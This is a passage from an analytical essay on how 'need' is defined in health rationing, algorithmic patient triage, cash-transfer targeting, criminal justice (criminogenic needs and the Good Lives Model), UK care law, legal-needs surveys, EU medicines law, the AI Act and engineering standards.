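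A health service could add another principle to decide such cases, impose a weighting anyway, or leave the choice to whoever is in charge. Herlitz sees serious problems with all three options. Software that ranks patients by a single score imposes a weighting, even if its developers didn't realize they had chosen one.

### Two countries that ration by severity

Norway and Sweden both include severity in their rules for setting health care priorities. According to *Needs assessment in long-term care*, Norway gives a measure higher priority if the patient's condition is more severe, the expected benefit is greater, or the measure takes fewer resources.

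*Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion* (Barra, Broqvist and colleagues, 2019) describes how Norwegian commissions argued over how to measure severity. In 2014 the Norheim commission proposed "health loss", the number of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) by which a person's whole life, past and future, falls short of a norm of 80. The proposal met strong opposition. A year later the Magnussen commission proposed "absolute shortfall", which counts only the future QALYs a patient stands to lose compared with a healthy person of the same age.

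The change can reverse the order of two patients, as these invented figures show.

| | Woman of 40, ill since childhood | Man of 70, always healthy until now |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs so far | 25 | 70 |
| QALYs still to come with the illness | 32 | 2 |
| QALYs a healthy person of that age could expect | 42 | 14 |
| Health loss | 80 − 57 = 23 | 80 − 72 = 8 |
| Absolute shortfall | 42 − 32 = 10 | 14 − 2 = 12 |

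The woman is much worse off when measured by health loss, because she has already missed so much good health, but the man has priority under absolute shortfall. Norway now uses absolute shortfall, so a patient's earlier years of illness no longer count.

Swedish law bars officials from considering a patient's age, and most people there have taken this to be an obstacle to measuring severity by absolute shortfall. Instead, the Swedish agency that decides which medicines to subsidise accepts higher prices for more severe conditions. Its decisions in the years before 2019 suggested a limit of about 1,000,000 kronor per QALY for the most severe conditions, 750,000 for severe ones and 500,000 for moderate ones. Under these limits, a medicine at 900,000 kronor per QALY would qualify for patients with the most severe conditions but not for those with severe ones, even if each patient gained the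 same amount of health. *Adaptation and illness severity* reports that England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has also decided to give extra weight to severity.

Another Norwegian commission, which studied municipal services in 2018, wanted a set of basic needs to take priority over severity, with no test of cost-effectiveness. This resembles Wiggins's idea of vital needs that totals cannot override. However, the commission did not define these basic needs.

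### When cost stands in for need

American hospitals run care-management programmes that give patients with complex conditions dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to choose which patients to offer them to. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used commercial algorithm using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

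The manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, care in that year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

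The two findings fit together because hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Every patient in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, inflexible jobs, mistrust of doctors and discrimination by them. Medical spending is roughly a record of the care that people asked for and got, so an accurate forecast of it will understate the needs of people who tend to go without care.

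Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect by swapping healthier white patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This simulation relied on knowing how ill people turned out to be, which no hospital knows in advance. The researchers also trained three new models on the same kind of data with different targets, and these are a better guide to what a developer could achieve. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

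| What the model predicted | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while doctors made much less difference. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of the people who joined the programme, and would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

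The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it tried predicting an index combining health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent to 7,758.

This case is about race, as people often say, but it is also about whose goals set the standard. The mistake was to treat the payer's goal as if it were the patient's. Hospitals ran the programme partly to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues say that cost was a reasonable thing to predict for that purpose.

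The new target, a count of chronic conditions, measures severity, so it still relies on hospitals' assumption that the sickest patients will benefit most from the programme. A patient with six conditions might already manage them well, or might be too ill for a nurse's phone calls to help. To find the patients who would benefit most, hospitals would have to estimate what would happen to each patient with and without the programme, which is much harder than making a forecast.

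### What researchers did next

Some researchers still work on predicting health care costs. *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (2025) aims to predict costs more accurately for high-need patients, partly to reduce disparities in care. Better accuracy may help an insurer, but it would not have fixed the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because its cost predictions were already about right for both groups. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) rightly argues that a spending forecast can inform prices and reserves but may be the wrong way to find people who would benefit from more care.

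Other researchers try to score benefit itself. In the experiments for *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026), a patient's benefit b is

b = 0.5h + 0.5s

where h is the patient's number of chronic illnesses and s is the avoidable cost that enrolment would save, both converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A patient with many illnesses and small savings (h = 0.8, s = 0.2) scores 0.5, and so does one with few illnesses and large savings (h = 0.2, s = 0.8). So half of the "benefit" goes to whoever pays the bills. The other half again assumes that people with more illnesses have more to gain. The score only supplies test data for a method of allocating resources, but a hospital that copied it would be making the old assumptions under a new name.

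Adelman, Olivares-Nadal and Xie (2026), in *Optimizing Treatment Allocation to Maximize the Health of a Population*, come closer to measuring capacity to benefit. They predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment, then adjust for later effects, including how long the patient would occupy a place that someone else could have. A patient gets a place if this "adjusted impactability" is above a threshold. In simulations based on 2018 data from Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, this rule did better than one that ignored later effects. Over the longest period they tested, it gained more than 1,500 days at home each year for every 1,000 patients, or about a day and a half per patient.

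Those gains assume that the predicted outcomes are correct. Although the rule caps the death rate, it gives patients no extra weight for being worse off, which on Herlitz's account is half of what makes a need great. Herlitz's Ben would probably not get a place.

The Obermeyer study is now a standard warning for developers of other kinds of AI. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) cite it in *Alignment Plausibility* in arguing that developers of chatbots that offer mental health support should write down the values they want, because users' preferences are also only a proxy. Writing the values down would make it easier for others to object to them. But "health need" was already written down as the purpose of the care-management algorithm, and the problem came from what the developers measured.

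### The poorest households and the ones that gain most

*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a cash programme in Kenya to directly compare helping the worst off with helping those who gain most. In the programme, the charity GiveDirectly made one-time payments of about $1,000 to poor rural households. According to a project summary of the same name, the experiment covered 653 randomised villages.

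In their 2022 working paper, the researchers used data on 4,749 eligible households. They used each household's initial characteristics, such as its size, to predict how much it would consume without the money and how much the money would add. They used a machine-learning method designed to find who responds more to a treatment. They then divided the households in half twice, once by predicted deprivation and once by predicted gain.

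The most deprived half of households consumed 45 per cent less per person than the half that gained most from the cash, but the cash raised consumption by 64 per cent more in the half that gained most. Households headed by young or old people were more likely to be among the poorest, while those headed by middle-aged people were more likely to gain a lot. Households that had applied for a loan in the past year also tended to gain more, which suggests that some households had good uses for money but could not borrow it.

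To choose between the groups, a planner has to decide how much more a gain matters when it goes to someone poorer. Suppose one household lives on 100 a month and would gain 10, while another lives on 150 and would gain 20. If the planner values consumption by its logarithm, the gains are worth ln(110/100) ≈ 0.095 and ln(170/150) ≈ 0.125, so the better-off household should get the money. If the planner cares more about poverty and values consumption x at −1/x, the gains are worth about 0.0009 and 0.0008, so the poorer household should get the money.

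Using the real data, Haushofer and colleagues found that planners with a conventional range of such values would choose at least as many households from those that gained most as from the most deprived. In the 2022 version, they wrote that choosing by deprivation alone was generally unattractive even for a highly redistributive planner. In the published version, they make an exception for planners with "extremely redistributive" preferences.

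One result in the working paper was an exception. More deprived households seemed to gain more on an index of food security, as Maslow might have expected. The researchers doubt this result because the index appears to reflect food per person, and every household received the same sum regardless of its size. When they looked at total food consumption instead, they found the usual trade-off. Their point about the index is fair, but food per person could reasonably be the right measure, because it is closer to what a child in a large family gets to eat.

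Only the poorest 35 to 40 per cent of households in the treated villages were eligible, so the study compares poor households with one another and gives no reason to send the money to rich ones. It also covers only one programme, and Niehaus is a co-founder of GiveDirectly. Still, random assignment makes the study much better evidence about who gains than hospitals usually have about their care programmes.

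A small expected gain from aid can be a sign of need. A household may gain little from $1,000 because no one in it is fit to work or there is no market nearby, and these may also be the reasons it is poor. Haushofer and colleagues suggest giving cash to those who can use it best, while working to remove whatever prevents the most deprived from benefiting. A planner who recorded only the small expected gain would miss the need to remove these obstacles.

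### Criminogenic needs

In health care, meeting a need is supposed to benefit the person who has it, even when insurers distort the measurement. Prison and probation services use the word differently. A "criminogenic need" is a changeable fact about a person that makes them more likely to offend again, such as a drug habit or friends who steal.

The Canadian psychologists Don Andrews, James Bonta and Robert Hoge built the idea into the risk-need-responsivity model, which they set out in *Classification for Effective Rehabilitation* (1990). Services should give the most help to people at the highest risk of reoffending (risk), direct it at criminogenic needs (need), and deliver it in a way that suits how each person learns (responsivity). Andrews and Bonta later listed eight main risk factors. A criminal record cannot be undone, but the other seven can change:

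- attitudes that favour crime
- friends who commit crimes
- impulsive, aggressive or callous patterns of behaviour
- family or marital problems
- trouble at school or work
- drug or alcohol misuse
- a lack of satisfying ways to spend free time that don't involve crime

Andrews and Bonta class low self-esteem, general distress and poor physical health as non-criminogenic, so they would not expect treating these problems to reduce crime by itself. A prison may still treat them for humane reasons, or because someone who is very distressed cannot concentrate on a course.

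Officials score these needs with structured interviews. One of the best known, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, has 54 items in ten areas, including companions, accommodation, and alcohol and drug problems. Officials use the total score to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, and the scores in each area to help decide what to work on. This is a gap account, in which the required level is the one associated with a low rate of reoffending.

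In the United States, the First Step Act of 2018 requires the federal Bureau of Prisons to assign prisoners to programmes according to their criminogenic needs. The Bureau estimates risk with a tool called PATTERN and assesses needs separately with another, SPARC-13, which covers thirteen areas: anger and hostility, antisocial peers, cognitions, dyslexia, education, family and parenting, finance and poverty, medical needs, mental health, recreation and fitness, substance use, trauma, and work.

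The results affect when people leave prison. Eligible prisoners earn ten days of credit for every thirty days they take part in recommended programmes or activities, and five more if they have stayed at minimum or low risk. They can use the credits to move earlier to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release.

The thirteen areas count as needs by different standards. Antisocial peers are on the list because of their link with crime. But a prisoner with diabetes needs insulin whether or not it affects his offending, and Andrews and Bonta would not call most trauma criminogenic. Mixing the standards may do no harm while there are enough places for everyone. When places run short, labeling both as needs does not help an official choose between a trauma group and a course on criminal thinking.

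Research on criminogenic needs also has a problem like the one with medical costs. Researchers usually identify these needs by checking who is arrested or convicted again, because nobody has a record of every crime. Obermeyer and colleagues note that crime figures partly reflect how closely the police watch different groups. A factor that makes people more likely to be caught could therefore look like one that makes them more likely to offend.

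### Ward and Stewart's objection

Tony Ward and Claire Stewart challenged this use of the word in *Criminogenic Needs and Human Needs* (2003). They argued that criminogenic needs are instrumental. A prisoner "needs" to drop his friends so that he will commit fewer crimes, which is mainly other people's goal. Human needs, by contrast, are conditions that everyone requires to live well, and Ward and Stewart drew on self-determination theory to identify them.

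They then connected the two kinds of need. People who offend have the same human needs as everyone else, but lack the skills or circumstances to meet them without harming others. Criminogenic needs are signs that these skills or circumstances are missing. If a programme helps people meet their human needs in acceptable ways, their risk of reoffending should fall too, and they will have a reason of their own to take part.

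Ward and colleagues developed this into the Good Lives Model, which lists "primary goods" that all people seek, including health, knowledge, good work, play, autonomy, inner peace, friendship, community, creativity and pleasure. A life plan can go wrong because a person pursues a good by harmful means, neglects other goods, pursues goods that conflict, or lacks the abilities and opportunities the plan needs.

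Suppose a young man belongs to a gang that gives him friends and respect. An official who follows the risk-need-responsivity model would record the gang as a criminogenic need and try to separate him from it. A therapist who follows the Good Lives Model would see the gang as a harmful satisfier and would want to know where else he could find friends and respect before asking him to leave it.

In a 2011 paper, Andrews, Bonta and Stephen Wormith asked whether adding the Good Lives Model would "contribute to effective crime prevention". They concluded that it offered little new, because the risk-need-responsivity model already calls for respectful treatment, builds on people's strengths and helps them find rewards outside crime. They also worried that therapists who aimed at personal fulfilment would neglect criminogenic needs. For example, a burglar who gains confidence but still sees nothing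 wrong with burglary may commit burglaries with more confidence. Ward, Pamela Yates and Gwenda Willis replied in 2012 that the Good Lives Model keeps the principles of risk, need and responsivity, and adds an account of why an offender would want to change, which those principles lack.

Ward and Stewart seem right about the concept. A criminogenic need, like the noise limit in Shaw's example, depends on someone else's standard. The public has good reason to want the young man out of the gang, but that alone doesn't mean he needs to leave for his own good. He may, since gang members often end up injured or in prison, but that requires a separate argument. Whether meeting human needs is the best way to prevent crime is another question, which depends on evidence.

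### What happens to reoffending

Andrews and colleagues have more of that evidence. In *Does Correctional Treatment Work?* (1990), they pooled earlier studies of correctional treatment. Treatment that followed their principles had an average correlation of 0.30 with lower reoffending, compared with 0.13 for treatment they could not classify and −0.06 for treatment they judged inappropriate. If the treated and comparison groups were the same size and half of all the people in them reoffended, a correlation of 0.30 would mean that 35 per cent of the treated group reoffended, compared with 65 per cent of the other group. However, the same researchers designed the principles and decided which programmes followed them.

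Karl Hanson and colleagues (2009) later pooled 23 studies of treatment for people who had committed sexual offences. On average, 10.9 per cent of treated people committed another sexual offence, compared with 19.2 per cent of people in the comparison groups. Programmes that followed more of the three principles had larger effects. Few of the studies were well designed, so some of the difference may come from existing differences between the people who received treatment and those who did not.

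Randomised trials are less encouraging. Gabrielle Beaudry and colleagues (2021) combined 29 trials, with 9,443 participants in total, of psychological treatment in prison. Treatment reduced the odds of reoffending by 28 per cent overall, but when the researchers excluded smaller trials, the reduction fell to 13 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Not all of these trials tested the risk-need-responsivity model, so they are a reason to doubt large claims for prison treatment in general.

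The Good Lives Model has less evidence behind it. Jaimee Mallion and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research and found that programmes based on the model did about as well as standard ones and seemed to motivate participants more. But there were few studies, and many measured attitudes or engagement rather than new offences. Nobody has yet shown whether the model prevents more or less crime than its rival.

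If the two approaches turn out to be equally good at preventing crime, the choice between them will depend on what prisons owe the people in them. Andrews and Bonta could judge the approaches equally good overall. Ward could say that his programme is better because it also aims to improve participants' lives, and that this counts even if nobody outside the prison benefits.

### One prisoner and two standards

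In a hypothetical case, a man serving a sentence for burglary has panic attacks, reads poorly, and has only friends who steal. The prison has one place left on a course, and how staff use it would depend on how they define his needs.

| Definition of need | Whose end sets the standard | What the prison would offer |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of illness | His | Treatment for panic attacks, if they are his worst health problem |
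| Capacity to benefit | His | Whichever treatment would improve his health most |
| Criminogenic need | The public's | Help to find work and friends who don't steal |
| Good Lives Model | His, provided that he harms no one | A plan that starts with what he values, such as reading to his daughter |

Reading lessons might meet the needs in several rows, since they could help him get a job and read to his daughter. The panic attacks are a harder case. Suppose the prison treats them, he sleeps properly for the first time in years, and a follow-up study finds that men who had the treatment commit just as many burglaries as before. A manager who counts only criminogenic needs would have good reason to close the clinic, but a doctor would say the treatment had worked.

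## How law and computing define needs

Lawmakers have to write down who qualifies as having a need, because that person may be entitled to something. Officials who apply the law therefore have less freedom to disagree than a prison manager and a doctor discussing whether treating a man's panic attacks met a need. Software engineers also write down their definitions, so that a client can check whether a finished product does what people need it to do.

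### Care needs in England

Under the Care Act 2014, an English council must assess any adult who appears to need care and support, and must usually meet the needs that are "eligible". *The Care and Support (Eligibility Criteria) Regulations 2015*, which the care minister Norman Lamb signed, set three conditions:

- The adult's needs come from a physical or mental impairment or illness, or are related to one.
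- Because of those needs, the adult cannot achieve at least two of ten outcomes.
- This has, or is likely to have, a significant impact on the adult's well-being.

The ten outcomes are eating properly, keeping clean, managing toilet needs, dressing suitably, using one's home safely, keeping it habitable, having family or other personal relationships, taking part in work, education or volunteering, using local services and facilities, and caring for one's children. The list is universal in practice, though nobody derived it from a theory of harm. It is close to Braybrooke's list, since several outcomes are things a householder, parent, worker or citizen has to do.

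The regulations also specify how well adults must be able to achieve an outcome. Adults count as unable to achieve it if they need help, if managing alone causes them significant pain, distress or anxiety, if doing so endangers anyone's health or safety, or if it takes them much longer than normal. A woman who takes an hour to dress herself therefore counts as unable to dress.

The widower would probably have no eligible need for company, however lonely he was, because grief is not an illness. If he became severely depressed, stopped eating properly and lost touch with his friends, he probably would have one.

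Carers have a separate test with no minimum number of outcomes. A carer qualifies if caring puts their own health at risk and this is likely to affect their well-being significantly. A carer who is still coping can therefore have an eligible need because of what may happen to them, which is hard to explain under Wiggins's definition of a need.

The adult test is about what people can do without help, so a need still counts when someone else is already meeting it. Suppose a disabled man's daughter cooks for him and cleans his house. He still has eligible needs, but under the Act the council does not have to meet those that a carer is already meeting.

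In Wales, under *The Care and Support (Eligibility) (Wales) Regulations 2015*, a need can also arise from age, dependence on alcohol or drugs, or "other similar circumstances", so a lonely man of seventy is more likely to pass the first step. But a need is not eligible if the person can meet it with help from others who are able and willing to give it. The disabled man with the helpful daughter would therefore have eligible needs in England and perhaps none in Wales, although neither council would have to provide his meals.

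### Who decides, and how they describe the need

The Care Act requires English councils to start by assuming that adults are the best judges of their own well-being, and to ask what they want to achieve. But the council decides whether their needs are eligible for support. Before April 2015, councils also chose how severe a need had to be to qualify, using four national bands, so the same person could be eligible in one area but not another. The current criteria are a national minimum. Councils may still meet needs that fall below it, according to *Eligibility for Care Act support*, a guide from the housing charity Shelter.

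Because the rule counts outcomes, it measures the number of areas of life a condition affects better than the severity of its effect on any one of them. For example, a man who cannot use the toilet alone but manages everything else misses only one outcome, so the council has no duty to help him. In practice, he would probably also have trouble keeping clean or going out, and an assessor could count that.

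The help a person receives can also depend on how the council words their need. In 2011, under earlier legislation, the UK Supreme Court decided the case of Elaine McDonald, who had to urinate several times a night and could not safely reach a toilet alone. Her council first recorded that she needed help to use a commode. It later proposed incontinence pads, which cost less than a night-time carer, although she was not incontinent. Four of the five judges accepted that later reviews had in effect reassessed her need more broadly, as one that pads could meet. Lady Hale disagreed, arguing that needing help to get to a toilet is different from being incontinent.

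Philosophers and planners give good reasons for separating a need from its satisfiers, and the council could say it had done that. But the broader description left out McDonald's dignity, which mattered to her. A description that allows several solutions still has to include everything the person would lose if the council chose the wrong one.

### Legal need

Open Society Justice Initiative's *‘Legal need’ and legal needs surveys* (2016) explains that a legal need arises when citizens or businesses require support from legal services to resolve a problem with a legal dimension. This need is instrumental because the support is a means to resolving the problem. It isn't always a human need, since businesses can have it too.

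*Legal Needs Surveys and Access to Justice*, guidance from the OECD and the Open Society Foundations, defines legal need as a gap in "legal capability". People have a legal need when they lack the knowledge, skills or confidence to deal appropriately with a legal problem without support. The need is unmet if they deal with the problem badly because they could not get effective support.

Suppose a landlord keeps two tenants' deposits without good reason after they move out. One tenant knows the rules and gets her money back by writing a firm letter, so she has a legal problem but no legal need. The other doesn't know that he can challenge the landlord, so he has a legal need, which an advice centre could meet. If he gives up because the advice centre has closed, his need is unmet.

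He might never describe his problem as legal. Researchers therefore ask about "justiciable problems", Hazel Genn's term in *Paths to Justice* (1999) for problems that raise legal issues whether or not the people who have them realise it. According to the OECD, surveys ask whether people had such problems, whether and where they looked for help, and how they tried to resolve them. The answers are partly reports of experience, but the conclusion that someone had a legal need is normative in Bradshaw's terms, because researchers reach it by comparing the answers with a standard.

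That standard is vague. "Appropriately" presumably means something like a fair result by a fair process, even if the tenant loses because the landlord is right. A survey has to approximate this by asking how serious the problem was, whether the respondent understood their rights, and whether they got the help they wanted.

A survey's choice of questions can considerably change its estimate of unmet legal need. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 adults, 400 had a legal problem, 300 of those lacked the capability to deal with it alone, and 120 of those 300 did not get adequate help. So 12 per cent of adults had an unmet legal need. If 50 of those 120 had only trivial problems and the researchers counted only serious ones, the figure would fall to 7 per cent.

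This uncertainty matters less in a survey than in a council's decision. If a survey misclassifies the tenant, a percentage will be slightly wrong, but he will not lose a service. The guidance is mainly for governments that want to know how many people go without help, and the American Bar Foundation's *State of the Art in Civil Legal Needs Surveys* (2025) lists it among the global frameworks for measuring this. A government that used the same questions to decide who gets a free lawyer would need much better evidence about each person.

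### Unmet medical need in European law

The European Union's 2026 reform of its medicines laws includes a definition of unmet medical need. Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), an announcement from a research network for children's medicines, the new regulation and directive appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December and will enter into force on 23 December. Most of their provisions will apply from December 2028.

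The definition is in Article 83 of the compromise text of the directive from the Council of the European Union (2026). It applies to medicines, not patients. A medicine addresses an unmet medical need if it is for a life-threatening or severely debilitating disease and meets either of two conditions:

- The EU has authorised no medicine for the disease.
- The new medicine brings a clinically relevant improvement over the existing authorised options, either because it works better or because it is safer and works at least as well.

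The European Commission's 2023 proposal was stricter. To address an unmet medical need, a medicine had to meet two conditions. First, the disease either had no authorised medicine or still caused high morbidity or mortality. Second, the new medicine meaningfully reduced morbidity or mortality. *The Commission’s criteria to define unmet medical need*, from the European drug industry federation EFPIA, reproduces the wording.

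Both versions combine a gap with a judgment about which gaps are serious enough. But under the agreed version, the gap can depend on what someone has invented. Suppose an existing drug controls a severe disease in 60 per cent of patients, and a company develops one that controls it in 75 per cent. If regulators accept that the difference is clinically relevant, the new drug addresses an unmet medical need. Before it existed, a doctor could say that 40 per cent of patients were still ill, but no one could have said how many of them a medicine could help. Need defined this way is close to what health economists call capacity to benefit, and it resembles severity only in requiring that the disease be grave.

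A decision that a medicine addresses an unmet medical need is worth money to the company that makes it. Sidley's *EU Pharma Package* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that companies will normally get eight years in which competitors cannot rely on their trial data and one more year in which cheaper copies cannot go on sale. A medicine that addresses an unmet medical need gets an additional year, for a total of ten years instead of nine. Companies can get the same extra year in other ways, such as by running certain comparative trials and applying for approval in the EU first. Sidley also warns that a medicine's status may affect what national health systems agree to pay for it.

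Many of the groups that commented wanted a broad definition. EFPIA's *Addressing unmet medical need* (2023) proposes including any condition that authorised interventions do not adequately prevent, treat or diagnose. In 2024, RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that patient groups found the Commission's version too narrow. Cardiologists had a similar worry about common heart conditions whose treatments work poorly, according to the European Society of Cardiology's *EU pharmaceutical reform shows the value of sustained advocacy*. The society welcomed the agreed text.

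They have a point, because a patient whose only treatment causes severe side effects can be very badly off. But each extra year delays cheaper copies, and if the definition is so broad that almost every new medicine addresses an unmet need, the reward no longer encourages companies to work on the diseases they have neglected. EFPIA's members would also benefit from a broad definition, whether or not patients did.

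When companies first apply for approval of a medicine, they must show that it meets the definition, and regulators decide whether it does. The European Medicines Agency will write guidelines on what counts as a relevant improvement, taking account of survival, symptoms, quality of life and side effects, and should consult patients. The exact threshold will be unclear until the agency writes those guidelines.

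### Vulnerability in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) does not include "need" in its list of definitions. The closest idea is vulnerability. Article 5 bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Significant harm is a standard Wiggins would recognise, but the ban only stops companies from making things worse. A chatbot that does nothing for a lonely, bereaved man's need for friends does not break the rule. It might break the rule if it plays on his loneliness until he stops seeing his friends. Because the Act does not list loneliness or grief, a lawyer would first have to argue that bereavement is a "specific social situation", or that the chatbot exploited a vulnerability due to his age.

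The Act also applies its duties for high-risk AI, such as risk management and human oversight, to systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. These duties apply to how the software judges eligibility, but the definition of need it uses still has to come from another law.

### User needs in engineering

In engineering, the international standard for user needs reports (ISO/IEC, 2013) defines a user need as a prerequisite for a user, or a set of users, to achieve an intended outcome in a specific context of use. In the standard's example, a presenter giving a talk with a fixed time limit needs to know how much time is left in order to finish on time.

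This definition is the formula "A needs X for Y" with a setting added, and the need is instrumental. For example, someone addicted to online betting needs a quick way to deposit money to bet before a race starts. This qualifies as a user need, and a designer would have to find a reason outside the definition for not meeting it.

A note to the definition, which the UK government repeats in Government Project Delivery's *Glossary*, specifies that a user need is independent of any proposed solution. This is consistent with Kaufman's view. The presenter needs to know the time, and a clock on the screen is only one way to meet that need. A colleague at the back of the room could hold up a card instead. According to another note in the standard, user needs often represent gaps between what is and what should be. But a need can exist without a gap, since the presenter still needs to know the time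 when there is already a clock on the wall.

Context matters because a prerequisite in one setting may be useless in another. CEN's *prEN ISO 25063*, a European version of a related standard, describes a context of use as a combination of users, tasks, goals, resources and environment. Under a later standard (ISO/IEC, 2023), if the context changes, engineers must specify it again before they judge quality. For example, a developer who tested a companion chatbot on commuters would have to test it again for people who use it alone at night.

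### From a user need to a requirement

A user need is still too loose for a contract, so engineers turn it into requirements. They start by collecting "stakeholder needs". *Stakeholder Needs and Requirements (glossary)*, from the systems engineering reference guide SEBoK, quotes a 2023 standard that uses this term to include wants, desires, expectations and perceived constraints. The broad definition is sensible when a team is collecting information, because clients rarely sort their wishes into categories. But once a wish is on a list headed "needs", later readers can easily overlook that nobody checked whether going without it would matter.

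Engineers then rewrite the list as structured, formal statements. The ISO/IEC standard for user requirements specifications covers statements of what users must be able to do with the system and statements of how well they must be able to do it. A client can use the second kind to decide whether to accept the product. ISO/IEC (2019) also calls for quality requirements that come with measures and criteria for evaluation.

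For the widower, a team might write:

| Stage | Statement |
|---|---|
| User need | A bereaved user needs to know when he has reached the time he chose to stop, in order to get enough sleep, when he is talking to the chatbot alone at night. |
| What he must be able to do | The user can choose a stopping time during the day, and the system tells him when he reaches it. |
| How well | In a test, at least 95 per cent of users over 65 notice the message within one minute. |

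Even the last statement isn't easy to test. If 19 out of 20 people notice the message, the result is exactly 95 per cent, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75 per cent. The team would need a much larger test or a lower target.

The statement also covers less than the need does. The widower might notice the message every night and keep talking, so the chatbot would pass its test without helping him sleep. Besides testing whether the product meets its requirements, the team must therefore check whether meeting them achieves the intended outcome, here by finding out how he slept.

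### Information needs and what people cannot ask for

In search, the relevant need is an information need. Robert Taylor's influential 1968 article on how librarians deal with questions described four stages of this need. It begins as a vague dissatisfaction, then becomes a conscious but rambling description, and then a proper question. Finally, the person adapts the question to what they think the library can handle, which Taylor called the "compromised" question, and a search query is a question of this kind.

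Nicholas Belkin took this further in 1980 with the idea of an "anomalous state of knowledge". People look for information because they notice a gap, contradiction or other problem in what they know about a topic or situation. But they usually can't specify what would fix it, because they lack the knowledge to do so. Belkin concluded that systems should not simply match documents to requests, because a request describes a document the person has never seen. With Robert Oddy and Helen Brooks, he then explored a design in which people describe their problem and the system looks for texts that might resolve it.

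Suppose the widower types "hearing dead wife's voice". Pages containing those words may include ghost stories and psychiatric textbooks. He may really be wondering whether he is losing his mind, and he might be relieved to read that such experiences are common after a bereavement. He did not ask whether it was normal, perhaps because it had not occurred to him that it could be.

Belkin's account also treats a need as a gap. Belkin's searcher can recognise that the gap has closed but could not have described the required state beforehand, whereas Kaufman's planner knows the required level before measuring the gap. The searcher's inability to describe that state is a serious problem for the hope, which Human and Watkins criticised, that people can simply tell a machine what they need.

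An information need can be trivial, such as wanting to know who won a football match in 1974. Tom Wilson argued in 1981 that it isn't a basic need, because people look for information to meet other needs. That seems right in most cases. A widower who needs reassurance, for example, might get it from a page about grief.

Researchers who compare search engines still need a fixed standard. In the long-running TREC evaluations, run by the US standards agency NIST, an assessor typically writes a short query and a fuller description of what would count as relevant, then judges the documents the systems find. This makes the results comparable, but it leaves out Belkin's problem, since the assessor can describe the need in advance.

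### Autonomy in human-computer interaction

Some researchers who study how people use computers start from a universal list of needs, usually the three in self-determination theory, as in METUX. But they may not mean the same thing by each need. In *How Does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?* (2023), Dan Bennett and colleagues reviewed thirty years of research in the field and found that "autonomy" and "agency" were used for many different things, including a feeling of control, practical independence and the expression of one's identity.

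They suggest that researchers specify which aspects they mean. For example, researchers could say whether they are studying if a person carries out an action, makes the decision behind it, or gets an outcome that fits their values. They could also say whether they mean the control people feel they have or the control they actually have, over seconds or years, and alone or with others' help.

These distinctions can reverse a study's conclusion about a feature. Suppose the chatbot ends each conversation at eleven at night because the widower asked it to at breakfast. Just after eleven he has less control than he would like, but over a month he has more control over his evenings than before. A researcher who asked him to rate his autonomy as the conversation ended could conclude that the feature was harmful, while one who asked the following week might find that it was the best thing about the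 product.

Bennett and colleagues do not show that any of these uses of "autonomy" is wrong, but a developer who cites a study of autonomy to support a claim about human needs should check which sense the researchers used.

### A threshold for people and a test for products

The definitions differ in what they measure against and in who applies them.

| Definition | Standard | Shortfall | Who decides | Kind of account |
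|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible care need, England | Ten outcomes and well-being | Cannot achieve two or more without help, pain, danger or delay | The council | Gap, using a universal list |
| Legal need | Dealing appropriately with a legal problem | Too little knowledge, skill or confidence to do so alone | Survey researchers | Instrumental, with a gap |
| Unmet medical need, EU | Treatment for a grave disease, as good as the new medicine offers | No medicine, or only worse options | Medicines regulators | Gap |
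| User need | The intended outcome | None required | The design team, after studying users | Instrumental |
| Information need | Knowing enough to deal with a situation | A hole or contradiction in what the person knows | The searcher, or an assessor in tests | Gap, usually instrumental |
| Autonomy in computing research | Varies | Varies | Researchers, often from users' ratings | Universal list, when it comes from self-determination theory |

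Anxiety about going out varies by degree, but the council must decide yes or no because its duty either applies or does not. It also has to treat similar people alike, plan its spending, and give reasons that a court can examine. The law therefore has to set a threshold that an official can apply using the evidence available.

Such a threshold can leave room for judgment. The English regulations repeatedly use the word "significant", and two careful assessors could disagree about what counts. Even so, the wording gives assessors something to look for and applicants something specific to dispute. The drawback is that people just above and just below the threshold may get very different help, even though their lives are almost the same.

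An engineer's pass mark applies to a product rather than a person, so it doesn't have to separate people who need something from people who don't. But two testers should be able to try the product and agree on whether it passed. Engineers therefore tend to use things they can count, such as seconds and completed tasks, and avoid words like "significant".

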